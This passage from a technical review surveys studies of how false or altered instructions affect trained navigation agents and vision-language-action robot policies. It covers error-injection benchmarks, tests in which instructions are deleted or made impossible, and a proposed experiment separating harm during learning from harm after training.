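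- **Visits to wrongly forbidden objects.** These are the most direct trace of a false warning. The count shows that exploration changed, as it did for the players who avoided harmless green blocks, but one also needs to know what reward the blocks would have brought.
- **Deaths.** Researchers should count them per step as well as per episode, because an agent that dies quickly has short episodes. An agent that stands still never dies, so the count means little without the reward. It also helps to record what killed the agent. Deaths at an object that the advice called safe are better evidence of harm than deaths at one it didn't mention.

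### Changing the text given to a trained agent

Many published figures on faulty text come from tests of agents that have already finished learning. Researchers alter the text and count how often the agents still succeed.

Taioli, Rosa and colleagues (2024) studied instruction errors in *Mind the Error! Detection and Localization of Instruction Errors in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, using an agent that walks through simulated homes. It might be told to leave the bathroom, turn left at a big clock and wait beside the bed. The agent moves forward 25 centimetres or turns 15 degrees at a time, and it succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the destination. The route it is given is closer to advice than to part of the task, since an agent could find the bed without it.

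The researchers introduced errors that a person with a poor memory of the house might make. They swapped left and right, replaced an object with one often found in the same room, or replaced a room with one that is often next to it. They then compared how the same trained agent performed with the correct and altered texts.

| Error | Pairs of texts | Wrong words in each | Relative drop in success |
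|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 1,609 | 1 | 18.64% |
| Object | 1,581 | 1 | 8.47% |
| Room | 1,032 | 1 | 6.66% |
| Room and object | 867 | 2 | 11.47% |
| All three | 793 | 3 | 30.64% |

An agent that succeeds 60% of the time with correct texts would succeed about 49% of the time after a direction error and 42% after all three.

Taioli and colleagues also trained a program to detect errors by comparing the text with what the agent saw on its way. Given one correct and one faulty text, the program rated the faulty one as more suspicious 94% of the time when that text contained all three errors. For direction errors alone, the rate was only 58%, where guessing gives 50%, so the most harmful single error was also the hardest to detect. The program flagged 25 of the 1,839 supposedly correct texts in the original test set, and eight of those were wrong, which shows that the control group of such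 a study can also contain natural errors.

Changing one word and leaving the rest alone makes for a clean comparison, but the scores are harder to interpret. Success still means reaching the original destination, so if the changed word names the last room, an agent that follows the altered text exactly counts as a failure. *NavBind* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2026) adds that an altered text may describe a route that doesn't exist. The test has no record of what an agent following the text would do in that case, so a change in behaviour doesn't prove that the agent followed the new words.

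A later benchmark, *NavTrust* (2026), tests seven navigation methods with corrupted images, depth readings and instructions, and finds substantial drops in performance. According to Sun and colleagues, the changes to the instructions do not alter the intended route. These changes therefore test whether an agent can cope with unusual wording, not whether false content misleads it.

Sun and colleagues compared the effects of two texts that are both correct, each for a different route. They used 1,648 pairs of recorded routes that share a stretch and then divide. An agent can reach the fork along either route, so each pair gave up to two test cases, 3,252 in all. Within each case, they kept the agent's view and history the same and gave it the complete text for one branch or the other. They then calculated the probability the agent assigned to each branch's moves under each text. An agent that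 uses the text should assign a higher probability to a branch's moves when it is given the text for that branch.

This was true of both branches in 80% of cases for StreamVLN and 71% for FutureNav, although their reported success rates are almost the same (54.4% and 54.5%). For Uni-NaVid, which has the highest reported success rate of the four models on one standard dataset, it was true in only 29% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. False text would also do little harm to a model that reacts so little to the text it is given.

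### Policies that ignore language

Tests of robot arms have shown the same problem more clearly. The arms are controlled by vision-language-action models, networks that take in camera images and a sentence and output movements. Many of these models succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. For *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) made 10,030 variants of these tasks, each with one of seven things changed, such as the camera position, the lighting or the wording. They left out variants that all or most of the tested models had solved, so scores on the remaining ones understate how well a model handles an average change.

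In 1,537 variants, a language model reworded the instruction without changing the task. A plate might become "the flat surface used for holding food". In a first test of ten policies, rewording lowered success rates by an average of 25.3 percentage points, the second smallest loss of the seven. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the strongest policies, fell from 97.1% to 81.5%. More recent policies can do better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2% on the reworded tasks, and a model tested in *RoboSeed* (2026) reached 83.9%.

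If rewording an instruction lowers a policy's success only slightly, the policy may understand the new wording, or it may hardly use the instruction. To find out which, Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without it on the LIBERO suite (a group of related tasks) that varies the objects. They also asked for tomato sauce in scenes where the policies had learned to pick up alphabet soup. Success dropped almost to zero, and the arm usually reached for the soup.

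Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, deleted the sentence on all four suites. (This is a different group from the one that corrupted the mathematics hints.)

| Policy | Sentence | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | given | 97.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | deleted | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| π0.5 | given | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% |
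| π0.5 | deleted | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |
| π0 | given | 96.8% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 85.2% |
| π0 | deleted | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% |

All tasks in the Goal suite share one scene, so only the sentence shows which task to do. In the other suites, the scene often reveals the task. The studies disagree about the Long suite, where Fei and colleagues saw OpenVLA-OFT's only large loss but the model kept 85.0% here. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also reports a collapse on Goal. When a modified π0 received a generic command such as "do something" for every task, it still solved 96.2% of the Object tasks, but only 5.4% of the Goal tasks.

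Fang, Feng and colleagues then asked the policies to do new but feasible tasks in the familiar scenes. OpenVLA-OFT did the new task in 0.4% of attempts and the old one instead in 78.6%. π0.5 did the new task in 13.2% and the old one in 60.9%. In one group of scenes, removing the object used in the old task raised average success on the new task from 20% to 40%, so the policies had the skill to do some of the tasks they had failed.

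A policy that ignores language looks robust to bad advice. Suppose a robot has learned to fetch a cup that is nearly always in the right-hand drawer. If it ignores hints about where the cup is, a wrong hint can't mislead it.

| Policy | Cup on the right, true hint | Cup on the right, false hint | Cup on the left, true hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the hint | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| Obeys the hint | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
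| Obeys, then tries the other drawer | succeeds | succeeds after a delay | succeeds |

If a study reports only the loss caused by false hints, the first policy gets a perfect score, even though the last column shows that it gains nothing from true hints. A small loss from bad advice is therefore a good sign only if the policy also does better with good advice when it needs help. Even then, the policy may use the words only to choose among memorised movements. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes this pattern, as well as policies that act on the scene alone. Putting the cup somewhere new would reveal whether the policy relies on memorised movements.

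A policy's failures can be misleading too. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) gave eight policies 1,413 instructions that no robot could carry out. Each instruction contradicted itself, named a missing object, assumed a false position or asked for something physically impossible. They tested each one with and without an added request to check whether the task made sense. For every attempt, they also ran the same policy from the same starting point with the valid instruction.

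When instructions contradicted themselves, π0.5 still completed the original task 93.8% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the valid versions. The older OpenVLA completed the original task 22.5% of the time under impossible instructions of all kinds, down from 78.7% under valid ones. Hou and colleagues examined the cases in which OpenVLA had succeeded with the valid instruction but failed with the impossible one. In many of them, it had apparently tried to do the original task and failed, rather than refusing. On average across all these cases, its gripper still made 69% of its usual approach towards the object, and its movements were only 37% weaker.

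Tests with impossible instructions need valid instructions as a control. When given a request to check the task, the policy π0-FAST completed the original task 20.8 percentage points less often under impossible instructions. But its success with valid instructions fell by 38.8 points, so the request had mostly made the policy worse overall.

### Harm during learning and harm afterwards

All of these tests use policies that no longer learn. They measure whether a policy follows bad advice or fails because of it, but not whether the advice would have slowed learning, how many deaths it would have caused during training, or whether the agent would have found out that the advice was wrong.

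A policy can do badly on one kind of test and well on the other. An agent that obeys every sentence it hears fails as soon as someone gives it a false warning, but if it can still learn, a few bad results might teach it to ignore the speaker. Another agent might have trained with a false penalty for touching green blocks and learned to avoid them even without text. Changing the text now has no effect on its behavior, so it looks robust, although bad advice has done it lasting damage.

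The robot policies are also a poor guide to reinforcement learning because most of them learned by imitating demonstrations. One of the ten policies in Fei and colleagues' first test, RIPT-VLA, was a version of OpenVLA-OFT with additional reinforcement learning. It solved 80.1% of the reworded tasks, against 81.5% for OpenVLA-OFT, so the extra training made little difference to how it handled language. However, that training included no false advice.

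One experiment could measure both kinds of harm. Researchers would train one group of agents with a true warning and another with a false one, counting deaths and visits to the forbidden object. They would then stop all learning and test each group with no text, a true text and a false text. The gap between the two groups when tested with no text is the lasting harm from learning with bad advice. The gap between one group's results with no text and with the false text is the harm the false text does to a trained policy. The study of mathematics models trained on corrupted hints and tested without hints comes close to the first comparison, and the study that altered a navigation agent's directions comes close to the second.
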